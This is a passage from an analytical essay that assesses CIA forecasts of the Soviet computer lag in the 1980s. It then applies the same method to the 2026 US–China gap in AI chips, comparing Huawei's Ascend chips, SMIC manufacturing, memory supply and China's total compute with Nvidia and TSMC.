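The forecast makes more sense if the analysts meant the forward-looking lag, the time the Soviets would need to match the newest American machines. That lag can jump when the leader introduces something much harder to copy. The analysts cited better American chips and packaging and the poor state of Soviet peripherals, which fits this reading. But nobody could have tested such a forecast until the Soviets matched the American machines of 1986. With a lag of five to ten years, that would have happened between 1991 and 1996.

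The analysts also contradicted themselves about the size of the change. In the paper's summary, they expected the American lead to increase only "slightly" over the rest of the decade, but later in the paper they forecast a much larger change.

By late 1986 there was little sign that the lag had jumped. In its account of a conference that November, the CIA put Soviet microelectronics at least two generations, or about five years, behind the United States and Japan. In March 1985 it had estimated a lag of three to five years for memory chips and four to six for microprocessors. The later figure was a minimum and came from expert opinion, so the lag may have grown somewhat, but growth of two or three years should have been noticeable.

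In June 1980, the CIA forecast that the Soviet bloc would be about 15 years behind if its mainframes in the late 1980s were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The same study estimated that the lag had been about seven years in the mid-1970s, so the analysts were predicting that it would roughly double.

The forecast was too pessimistic if it referred to the newest models. The second Ryad family had already reached that level in 1977. The CIA believed that by 1984 the Soviets were producing the ES-1036, the first model of a third family. It suspected this family would copy IBM's 303X and 4300 series, which dated from the late 1970s. Soviet factories were therefore likely to be delivering more advanced machines by the late 1980s than the 1980 study had predicted.

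The CIA's forecast of a growing lag was more plausible as a forecast of the computers most organisations would have. Soviet factories were making only about 1,200 Ryads a year in the late 1980s, so probably many users kept their older machines. The two readings of the forecast differ by about as much as the CIA expected the lag to grow.

Other estimates from the period differed even more. Wellman reports that in 1985 estimates of the overall "computer gap" ranged from ten to 15 years, while the CIA's figures for most kinds of equipment that year were between three and ten years. The two probably measured different things, and an analyst who took Wellman's range as the starting point and the CIA's as the result would have mistaken that difference for a narrowing of the Soviet lag.

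### Whether the lag would grow

Analysts did better when they predicted only whether the gap would widen or narrow. The intelligence agencies wrote in the 1983 estimate that Soviet microelectronics and computers were "not likely to keep up with Western developments". In 1985 the CIA expected the Soviets to fall further behind in all areas of computer technology.

Memory chips are the best evidence that the forecasts were right. By the Angstrem plant's dates, even counting its experimental batches, the Soviet lag grew from about one year for the 16K chip to between two and four years for the 256K chip. American and Japanese firms were producing the 256K chip by late 1984.

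The evidence for microprocessors is mixed. The CIA put the Soviet copy of Intel's 8086 six years behind the original, and Soviet plans in 1988 for 32-bit microprocessors implied the same lag. But the first figure is based on the earliest mention of a chip and the second on mass production, which usually came later, so the lag might have shrunk if the Soviets had kept to their schedule.

According to Paralogos, an enthusiast's website, large scientific computers of Soviet design fell further and further behind. The site dates one of them, the Elbrus-B, a successor to the BESM-6, to 1988. The site describes its information as sketchy, but its conclusion agrees with the CIA's forecast.

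The CIA had good reason to expect a growing gap because its analysts knew which American products were coming next, a firmer basis for a forecast than extending a past trend. American and Japanese firms had already made prototypes of the 1M memory chip. IBM planned to deliver a tape drive in 1985 that stored about 19,000 bits per inch, three times as many as its predecessor. The Soviet bloc's best drives stored 1,600, so IBM's advantage would rise from about four times to about 12 times unless the bloc introduced a better drive.

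The intelligence agencies' forecast for military technology as a whole was less successful. They expected the overall gap of about five years to narrow further. They thought more Soviet technologies would lag by no more than two or three years, which would make the weapons of the late 1990s nearly comparable in those fields.

The United States led in 13 of the 20 technologies on the Pentagon's list in 1986 and in 15 in 1990. Such counts are weak evidence, but this one is the best available check on whether the Soviets were catching up across the board, and it suggests they were not.

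The agencies had also forecast Soviet progress without studying American progress, although they acknowledged in the estimate that the size of the gap would depend on both. In its summary, the National Intelligence Council dealt with this by assuming that the United States would keep up a strong programme of military research, but such a programme could still produce either fast or slow progress.

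The agencies seem to have been right in one of their narrower forecasts, that the Soviets would adapt large-scale integrated circuits (chips with thousands of components) for military use by the end of the 1980s. By 1987 analysts were reporting that new Soviet chips often went into weapons even before full production.

Some public forecasts of a growing gap had much weaker foundations. Wellman quotes a 1988 *U.S. News and World Report* article, which cited a Soviet estimate that American computers would make roughly 50 billion more calculations a day than Soviet ones in 1990. That is about 580,000 a second. A single Soviet ES-1045 mainframe could perform 650,000 operations a second, according to specifications the CIA had collected, so one more of them would have closed the gap. The estimate must have been wrong or have referred to something much narrower than all computing. It could not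 support the magazine's prediction that the gap would widen, though that prediction may still have been sound.

### The forecast for 1995

Participants in the November 1986 conference expected the Soviets to be five to ten years behind in 1995. They gave the same range for 1986, so they were in effect predicting no change. The range was so wide that the lag could have doubled, from five years to ten, without proving them wrong.

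The CIA's account of the conference also gives a more precise forecast. Most experts believed that in 1995 the Soviets would have about the same technologies that the United States had when the account was written, which implies a lag of eight or nine years.

The forecast still looked sound in 1991, about halfway through the period. The National Academies panel that year put the Soviets at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies, but it relied on the government's estimates, so it was not an independent check.

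Production figures are a more independent test. The Soviets planned to increase computer equipment output by 18% a year through 1990, and experts at the conference concluded that they would fall far short of their targets if they relied on their own resources. Brykin's figures support the experts' doubts, at least for larger machines. When 70% of the five-year plan period had passed, Soviet factories had made only a little over half of the minicomputers and mainframes planned for the full five years.

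The more precise forecast would have been harder to meet. American and Japanese firms were making 256K memory chips in quantity by 1986. To have the same technology in 1995, the Soviets would have needed to turn Angstrem's experimental 256K chip into a regular product. They had four years left to do so when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### How the Soviet collapse affects the test

The experts had assumed in their forecasts that the Soviet Union would still exist in 1995, that the Communist Party would keep control of a centrally planned economy, and that the West would continue to restrict exports of advanced technology. By the end of 1991 the Party had lost power and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia soon had much better access to Western computers.

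The forecast of the lag cannot be tested, because the Soviet Union no longer existed in 1995. The experts' political forecast was wrong. They had argued that major change was unlikely, even on the scale of China's reforms in the mid-1980s, rather than merely assuming that the system would survive.

The break-up of the Soviet Union also divided the industry that the forecasts covered. Four of the five Soviet-made models that the CIA listed in the second Ryad family came from plants in Belarus, and factories in Ukraine made SM-2 and SM-4 minicomputers. By 1992 all these factories were outside Russia, so a lag measured for Russia in 1995 would not cover the same industry as the forecast. The Soviets had already lost their allied supplier of 256K dies when Germany reunified in 1990.

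The Los Angeles Times' *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley* describes Zelenograd in November 1996, when its companies had lost most of their government orders and laid off much of their staff. Some had turned down the heating and closed their canteens and kindergartens. Many former employees had started small businesses, including repair shops.

At the Kvant plant, 210 workers, a tenth of the number a decade earlier, were assembling 10,000 personal computers a month, or 120,000 a year, from components under a contract with IBM. By Brykin's figures, three Soviet ministries together had averaged only about 83,000 a year in the late 1980s. Kvant's output shows how quickly Russians could get modern computers once they had access to Western parts, but it is weak evidence of whether Russian factories could make the parts themselves.

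Chip production had survived partly through exports. The Mikron plant made 250 million chips a year and exported 80% of them, while Angstrem exported 70% of its output, mostly to South-East Asia. Angstrem's president said the company exported so much because Russia had too few manufacturers of the small appliances that most of its components were meant for. These exports suggest that the plants could make simple chips reliably and cheaply, but they do not show that the plants were close to the leading edge.

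A sales engineer from the American company Hewlett-Packard told the newspaper that the quality of chip manufacturing there was comparable to that in the United States. He was considering a partnership with local suppliers, so he had some reason to be polite. A factory can also make an old design well, so good quality doesn't rule out a long lag.

The lag in 1995 would have depended on which of these changes an analyst measured. A Moscow office that bought a current IBM computer had almost no lag in equipment, while factories that had lost their main customer had little prospect of developing a new generation of chips. If Angstrem made no progress beyond the 256K memory chip, its lag would have grown from about seven years in 1991 to about 11 in 1995. The extra four years would reflect the loss of funding and would not show how far a surviving Soviet industry might have advanced.

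It is therefore fairer to judge the forecasts on evidence from before 1992. Even that evidence is imperfect, because Gorbachev's reforms had already disrupted the old relationships between designers, factories and ministries. Wolcott quotes a Soviet engineer who said in 1991 that "everything has become more difficult now, but it wasn't any easier before". Some delays in the late 1980s may have been early effects of the collapse, but others, such as Angstrem's slow start on the 256K chip, began before the reforms had gone far.

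### Reviews of the CIA's record

Most of the later argument about the CIA concerned the Soviet economy, and computers received little attention. Critics such as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the agency of failing to see how badly the economy was doing. A *New York Times* editorial made a similar charge in October 1995.

In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin answered the critics by quoting the agency's own reports, many of them public from the start. They had described a declining economy since the mid-1970s. In 1989 the CIA thought it doubtful at best that Gorbachev could control the forces he had released, and in May 1991 it expected a major shift of power to the Soviet republics within a year unless a coup prevented it. MacEachin directed the Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he was defending work done under him, but the documents support his main point.

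They also show that the agency's view had changed a good deal since the 1986 conference. A forecast for 1995 made in mid-1991 would have had to allow for the possibility that the Soviet system would not last. Anyone who still cited the conference's figure was relying on a political judgement that the CIA no longer held.

A group of outside economists reviewed the agency's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991. They found most of its reports on Soviet economic growth accurate and timely, but criticised some of its methods, especially the scale it used to compare the Soviet and American economies. Similarly, the computer forecasters recognised that Soviet industry was struggling, but had more difficulty quantifying its position relative to the United States.

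The main retrospective on science and technology, Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, is more favourable. Smith concludes that the CIA did a good job overall, though it did not get every detail right, and bases this mostly on the agency's work on missiles, radars and satellites. The accompanying collection of documents includes a May 1986 CIA paper on the Soviet quest for supercomputers, but Smith's essay mentions them only in passing, so it provides little evidence about the computer estimates. Smith also notes that many scientific and technical reports were still secret.

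Estimates of Soviet missiles were often easier to check than estimates of Soviet computers. From 1961 the intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, was very large or fairly small. The argument ended when the Soviets paraded it through Moscow in November 1964 and analysts could see its size. Analysts could not determine the computer lag just by seeing a machine on display, because they also needed to know whether it worked and how many the factory could make.

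The same collection includes a forecast that quickly proved wrong. After the first two Sputniks in 1957, CIA analysts thought the third would most probably carry an animal. It carried scientific instruments instead. The analysts had listed that as a possibility but misjudged what the Soviets wanted to do with their rockets. Computer forecasts faced the same difficulty, because the date of a Soviet VAX depended on both whether the ministries gave it priority and whether engineers could build it.

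The physicist Frank von Hippel, commenting on Smith's essay, was more critical. He said the intelligence agencies had rejected good evidence from academic seismologists about the ground beneath the main Soviet nuclear test site, and argued that this led the Reagan administration to falsely accuse the Soviets of exceeding the limit on the size of tests. He wanted outside experts to review such work in future. The computer estimates did receive outside review in the 1980s, but several of the reviews relied on Goodman or on the government's own figures, so they were less independent than von Hippel wanted.

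## Chip-by-chip estimates of the US–China gap

The United States now restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and analysts again express the technology gap in years. Many of them compare AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. They usually compare chips from the US company Nvidia with those from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced equipment. The US–China gap in AI chips therefore partly reflects the gap between Taiwanese and Chinese factories.

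### Four years or five

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts Huawei's chips four years behind Nvidia's. It reasons that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In a summary of this work, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (24 September 2026), Somala and Bye expect the lag to stay at about four years until 2030.

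In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei and SMIC together were about five years behind TSMC in chip manufacturing. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure, which compares finished AI chips.

Huawei's plans imply that the manufacturing gap will shrink. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said in May that the company would start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. The figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing process, and a lower number means more densely packed transistors. TSMC aims to have its own 1.4-nanometre process in production by 2029, according to Epoch AI, which would leave Huawei only two years behind.

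But Huawei intends to reach that density by stacking layers of older, larger transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It divides the total number of transistors in all the layers by the area of a single layer. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) did the same calculation for a stacked chip from the American firm AMD. They got 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million for the chip Huawei plans for 2031. Huawei would still be more than five years behind by this measure.

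Huawei has good reason to promise rapid progress because it has customers to win. Nvidia has a less obvious interest in the gap looking small, because export controls cost it sales in China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance. His argument is stronger if Chinese chips are close behind. The AI company Anthropic and other supporters of controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Their argument requires a lead that is large enough to matter but that China could still close.

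Epoch AI has no chips to sell, but it depends heavily on specifications and plans that Huawei and Nvidia publish.

### Dating the Ascend 950DT

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the newer 950DT, which have the same calculating circuits but different memory. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released performance figures from 950DT machines that were already serving its users, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The 950DT was therefore first delivered no later than 2026, and analysts can date its lag the same way the CIA dated Soviet computers.

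The speed of an AI chip depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT performs about one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, while the four-year-old H100 performs almost two. The 950DT is faster than Nvidia's previous flagship, the A100, released six years ago in 2020, so it lags by between four and six years. Epoch AI's estimate of four years is the lower limit of that range.

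The 950DT reaches two petaflops with 4-bit numbers in a format called FP4. The H100 does not support FP4, but it is about as fast with 8-bit numbers. For a model that works equally well at either precision, the two chips are therefore about equal and the lag is four years. Nvidia's first chips to support FP4, the Blackwell generation, arrived in late 2024, so an analyst who compared only when each country's chips first supported FP4 would find a lag of two years.

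Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. It often matters more than computing speed when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly. The 950DT's bandwidth is 4 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second. That falls between Nvidia's published figures of 3.35 for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200 of 2024, so the lag in bandwidth is between two and four years.

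SMIC makes the calculating circuits of the 950DT on its N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process, which went into volume production in 2020. SMIC was shipping N+3 phone chips by late 2025, a lag of about five years. The lag is six years if measured to the delivery of the 950DT.

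| Measure | Ascend 950DT (2026) | Western match | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1 petaflop | Between the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022) | 4–6 |
| Highest speed in any format | 2 petaflops | H100 (2022) | 4 |
| Support for FP4 | Yes | Blackwell (2024) | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | Between the H100 (2022) and the H200 (2024) | 2–4 |
| Manufacturing process | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 (2020) | 5–6 |

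The choice of US product for comparison can change the estimated lag as much as it did for the Soviet SM-4 minicomputer. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's 950PR closely resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, since both reach two petaflops with 4-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Nvidia released that card in 2025 and Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, so the lag for this pair is about a year. But the RTX Pro 6000 is a graphics card much less powerful than Nvidia's best AI chips. CIA analysts got a similarly short lag when they compared a Soviet chip with Intel's 8088, a late and cheaper version of an older design.

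Analysts can also estimate the lag from the performance gap. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, performs 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times as many as the 950DT. If Nvidia's chips doubled in speed every two years, the 950DT would be five and a half years behind the B300. But Nvidia took only about three years to go from the H100's two petaflops to the B300's 13.5, partly by moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. At that pace, the 950DT is about three years behind the B300, which is itself about a year old, so the lag is again about four years.

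Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, while the lag stays at three to four years.

### Energy per calculation

The H100 draws up to 700 watts. The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second, so it would have to draw about 350 watts or less to use as little energy per calculation.

The 950DT probably draws more power than that. Shan and Patel (2026) tested a working 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* and found that it drew 203 watts with no program running. If the 950DT draws a similar amount when idle, it would have only about 150 watts left for running programs. The idle reading isn't conclusive, especially since the two versions have different memory, but it suggests that Huawei's energy lag is longer than four years.

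Ahmad and Wagner compared phone and laptop processors more directly. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip from late 2025, uses about 4.5 watts. A core in Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, is 57% faster at about the same power. The Huawei core therefore uses almost 1.6 times as much energy for the same work and is more than five years behind.

They also report that Apple's current low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core and uses only one watt. By those figures, Huawei's core needs 5.4 times as much energy. That ratio exaggerates the technology gap, because Apple designed its core to save energy and Huawei designed its core for speed. Neither comparison applies directly to AI chips, though SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 with the same process.

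### What engineers have found inside Chinese chips

Commercial laboratories now take chips apart much as American intelligence did with Soviet equipment, but they can often buy the chips, and they publish some of their results. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025), which specialises in this work, announced that it had obtained Huawei's previous flagship chip, the Ascend 910C, and had sent its first analyses to subscribers. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, the chip contained silicon from TSMC and parts from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

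Huawei's 910C was poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around American export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, before the United States restricted it. Soviet manufacturers had likewise put East German silicon into packages with Soviet markings.

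The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its design gives a clue to SMIC's yields. Huawei shrank the two main pieces of silicon, or dies, from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a fault.

If faults are scattered at random, the share of good dies is

e^(−DA)

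where D is the number of faults per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of faults, about 18% of 665-millimetre dies would work and about 35% of 400-millimetre ones. The smaller design would double the yield, at the cost of a less powerful chip. The 70% is an assumption, however, and a teardown of a working chip cannot reveal how many others failed.

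The best public evidence about SMIC's process comes from the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner's team at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut through the chip and measured its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. They compared it with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6. SMIC reached a similar density by forming its finest patterns in several steps, which adds cost and makes errors more likely.

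The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest processors. That measurement alone would put SMIC ahead of Intel, but Ahmad and Wagner call it cherry-picked. Intel carries power on the back of the chip, which leaves more room for wiring on the front, so the wires don't need to be as close together. CIA analysts drew a similar lesson from the Soviet ES-1050, whose 12-layer circuit boards looked advanced but did not make it fast.

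TechInsights also examined the Kirin 9030 and found that SMIC's N+3 process was substantially less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. The two laboratories' conclusions were compatible, and analysts of Soviet chips seldom had such corroboration. Huawei had been among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process until export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Six years later, SMIC had still not matched that process.

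The 12-gigabyte phones had Samsung memory chips of a generation that has shipped in volume since 2022, and Ahmad and Wagner concluded that these were current products rather than old stock. In the 16-gigabyte phones they found chips from both Samsung and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. The CXMT technology was about one generation older, though the package dated from November 2025.

Teardowns still have limits that the CIA would have recognised. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their finest measurements come from a few cross-sections. These showed how many steps SMIC had used to form a pattern, but not what kind of light its machines used. A phone chip is also much smaller than an AI chip, so it is easier to make without faults. And access could get worse, because China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025.

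### The lag at each level of the industry

A finished AI chip combines the work of several industries, and China is not equally far behind in all of them.

| Part of the industry | Basis of comparison | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Work per clock cycle in phone chips | 2–4 |
| Manufacturing process | Transistor density | 5–6 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two generations behind | About 4 |
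| Lithography tools | First use of extreme ultraviolet light | 7 so far, at least 11 by forecast |
| Software | Expert opinion | No agreed figure |
| Linked systems | Number of chips or speed of links | From 3 ahead to more than 3 behind |

Analysts can partly separate design from manufacturing by comparing how much work processors do per clock tick. A better manufacturing process allows a faster clock, but the work done per tick depends more on the design. By this measure, Ahmad and Wagner rated the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 level with a 2021 design from the British firm Arm, and its two smaller types of core close to Arm designs from 2023. The chip appeared in 2025, so the design lag was two to four years. These are general-purpose cores, and Huawei's AI chip designers may be further ahead or behind.

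Epoch AI puts Chinese manufacturers two generations behind the leaders in HBM. The newest generation in 2026 is HBM4, and two generations earlier was HBM3. HBM3 appeared in 2022 with the H100, so the lag is about four years. CXMT could make only a little HBM at the start of 2026, which is probably why Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR and saved its HBM for the 950DT. A first delivery date for Chinese HBM would not reflect this shortage.

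Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can form very small features in fewer steps. TSMC first used EUV for volume production in 2019, and Huawei was the only customer for that process. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. If that forecast is right, China's lag in EUV will be at least 11 years. The lag is still growing, as the Soviet lag in supercomputers was in 1984.

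SMIC's process lag is shorter because China can still buy older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published on 5 December 2026, Chris McGuire expected Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion machines, the most sophisticated of the older machines. Forecasts that SMIC's transistors will stay no more than twice the size of TSMC's would then need revising. SMIC's current lag reflects what Chinese engineers can do with foreign tools, and it would be longer for chips made entirely with Chinese tools.

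Experts disagree most about software. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese AI chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and in a 2026 study it put CANN, Huawei's system for programming Ascend chips, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. But in October 2026 Shan and Patel called Huawei's software and the tools around it "already mature and well developed". They were studying DeepSeek, whose engineers had written much of their own code for the chips. A company with less skilled programmers might find the same software much harder to use.

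Huawei released its CANN software in 2018, 11 years after Nvidia released CUDA, but that gap is little guide to how well either works today. Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced almost five times as much text with one program for running the model as with another. If chips double in speed every two years, that difference equals more than four years of hardware progress.

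Huawei is most competitive in linking many chips into one system. In 2025 it introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent connects 72, and its 576-chip version is not due until 2028, which puts Nvidia about three years behind by number of chips.

Huawei is behind Nvidia in the speed of its links. Each chip in the CloudMatrix can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, slightly less than an H100 could in 2022, so the lag was already more than three years when Nvidia's Blackwell systems were offering 0.9. Nvidia also has less need to link many chips, because its chips are more powerful. And Google already links 9,216 of its own AI chips, more than the 8,192 in the system that Huawei planned to ship at the end of 2026.

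Huawei advertises faster links for that system, about one terabyte a second per chip in each direction. Epoch AI points out that this is only the rate at which a chip can feed data into a shared network. Data for a distant chip may have to pass through several congested parts of that network, whereas Nvidia's 72 chips can all communicate at full speed at once.

### Announced chips and delivered chips

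Analysts of Soviet computers often had to guess whether an announced machine existed. Huawei now publishes detailed plans for its AI chips, a change that TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes as a move away from years of secrecy. These plans give analysts more evidence, but they also make it easier to mistake a planned chip for an existing one.

So far, Huawei has largely kept to its dates for the Ascend 950. In September 2025 it promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for late 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, and the 950DT was serving DeepSeek's users by 1 December. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* gave early 2026 for both, so an analyst who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the 950DT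 was most of a year late.

The specifications have been less reliable. Huawei announced the 950PR with a 4-bit speed of two petaflops, 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Reports collected by the market research firm TrendForce put the Atlas 350, a card that Huawei built around the chip, at 1.56 petaflops, 112 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes a second. If chips double in speed every two years, the lower speed adds about nine months to the lag. The Soviet ES-1030 mainframe fell even further short of its planned speed.

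Shan and Patel explain why such differences arise. Only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company sorts them by quality and sells many versions of the chip. The version they tested had the full 128 gigabytes. A single number for "the Ascend 950" may therefore describe the best version rather than the usual one.

Even the type of memory in the 950PR is in doubt. Huawei announced it as HBM of its own design, and Shan and Patel also call it HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. If Epoch AI is right, an analyst who counted the 950PR as the first Chinese AI chip with domestic HBM would underestimate China's lag in HBM. The CIA had the same trouble with the Soviet K555, which one source called a microprocessor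 and another did not.

In September 2026 Huawei brought its plans forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company now expects to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the 960DT would arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that some of its figures were not yet backed by a datasheet.

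Huawei also raised its targets. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the planned 4-bit speed of the 960PR is twice what the company had previously indicated. Epoch AI's full study, which used the older plan, projects that the Ascend 970 will be a fourfold improvement on the 950 and come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The 970 is due in late 2028, so the lag would be four years. Somala and Bye give the new target as a sevenfold improvement on the 950. If that refers to 4-bit speed, the 970 would reach about 14 petaflops, matching the B300 of 2025, and the lag would be three years.

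A revised plan can take a year off a forecast before anyone has made the chip. Much of the improvement would come from handling low-precision numbers more efficiently, so it would help less with work that needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Somala and Bye knew of the new plan but still expected the lag to stay at about four years.

Equipment purchases can suggest progress even earlier. To stack its AI chips, Huawei will need machines that bond one layer of silicon to another. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal, and Huawei does not plan to stack an Ascend chip until 2030. The Pentagon was less cautious in 1985, when it cited Soviet purchases of Western machines to explain a narrowing gap.

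### What DeepSeek's traffic adds

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for the model. Daily public use is much better evidence that a chip is in production than a display at an exhibition. A few working samples from a pilot plant could not have handled that traffic, so the 950DT had gone beyond the stage at which many Soviet chips stalled.

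DeepSeek's service is fast, according to its own figures. For requests averaging about 98,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds. The model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user. The headline in 凤凰网 gives this as the output of a single card, but the article describes it as the speed of a single stream of text. These measures can differ because one card can serve several users at once, and several cards can work together for one user.

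DeepSeek also reported that each card could read 929,600 tokens a second. But about 97% of those tokens repeated earlier text for which the machine had stored the results, so each card processed only about 26,000 new tokens a second. Anyone comparing the larger number with an Nvidia chip's would need to know what share of that chip's tokens were also repeats.

Running a finished model is also easier than training one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The live service shows that Huawei has since become a practical supplier of chips for running models. To estimate a lag from DeepSeek's results, an analyst would have to find out when Nvidia's chips first ran a comparable model as quickly and cheaply.

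## Estimates of total AI computing power in China and the United States

DeepSeek can serve its users with chips that are years behind Nvidia's because running a model is easy to divide among chips. Each request is separate, so two slow chips can serve about as many people as one chip that is twice as fast. Training is harder to divide because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging data and sit idle until it arrives. Weaker chips can therefore only partly replace stronger ones, but what a country can do with AI depends on how many chips it has as well as how good they are.

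For this reason, analysts now often estimate total compute, the combined capacity of all the AI chips a country or company can use, instead of a lag in years. The choice of measure matters for export policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that American rules focus on keeping China's chips a generation behind, and should focus instead on keeping America's total compute ahead. A country that can buy only older chips can still build up a lot of compute if nobody limits how many it buys.

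To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the older but larger Ascend 910C as 0.76 and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5.

### From wafers to finished chips

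An analyst who knows how many silicon wafers a factory starts can estimate how many chips it will finish:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip × share of packages that work

A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. At Epoch AI's illustrative fault density, 35% of them would work, giving 49 good dies, enough for 24 chips with two dies each. If one package in five then fails during assembly, about 20 chips are left.

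Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 20 chips per wafer, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. SMIC also has other customers, but even if only 10% of the dies worked, Huawei would need about a quarter of the 2026 capacity. Die yield is one of the hardest inputs to observe, but it probably does not limit Huawei's output this year.

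The tighter limit is the supply of HBM, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach the higher rate only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. If production grows steadily, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 will contain memory from only about 100,000 wafers. Applying the higher rate to the whole year, with no delay, would give 360,000. Epoch AI reports that its two assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

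### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI sorts Huawei's chips by where their memory comes from. The table multiplies its estimate for each kind by the chip's performance.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
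| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
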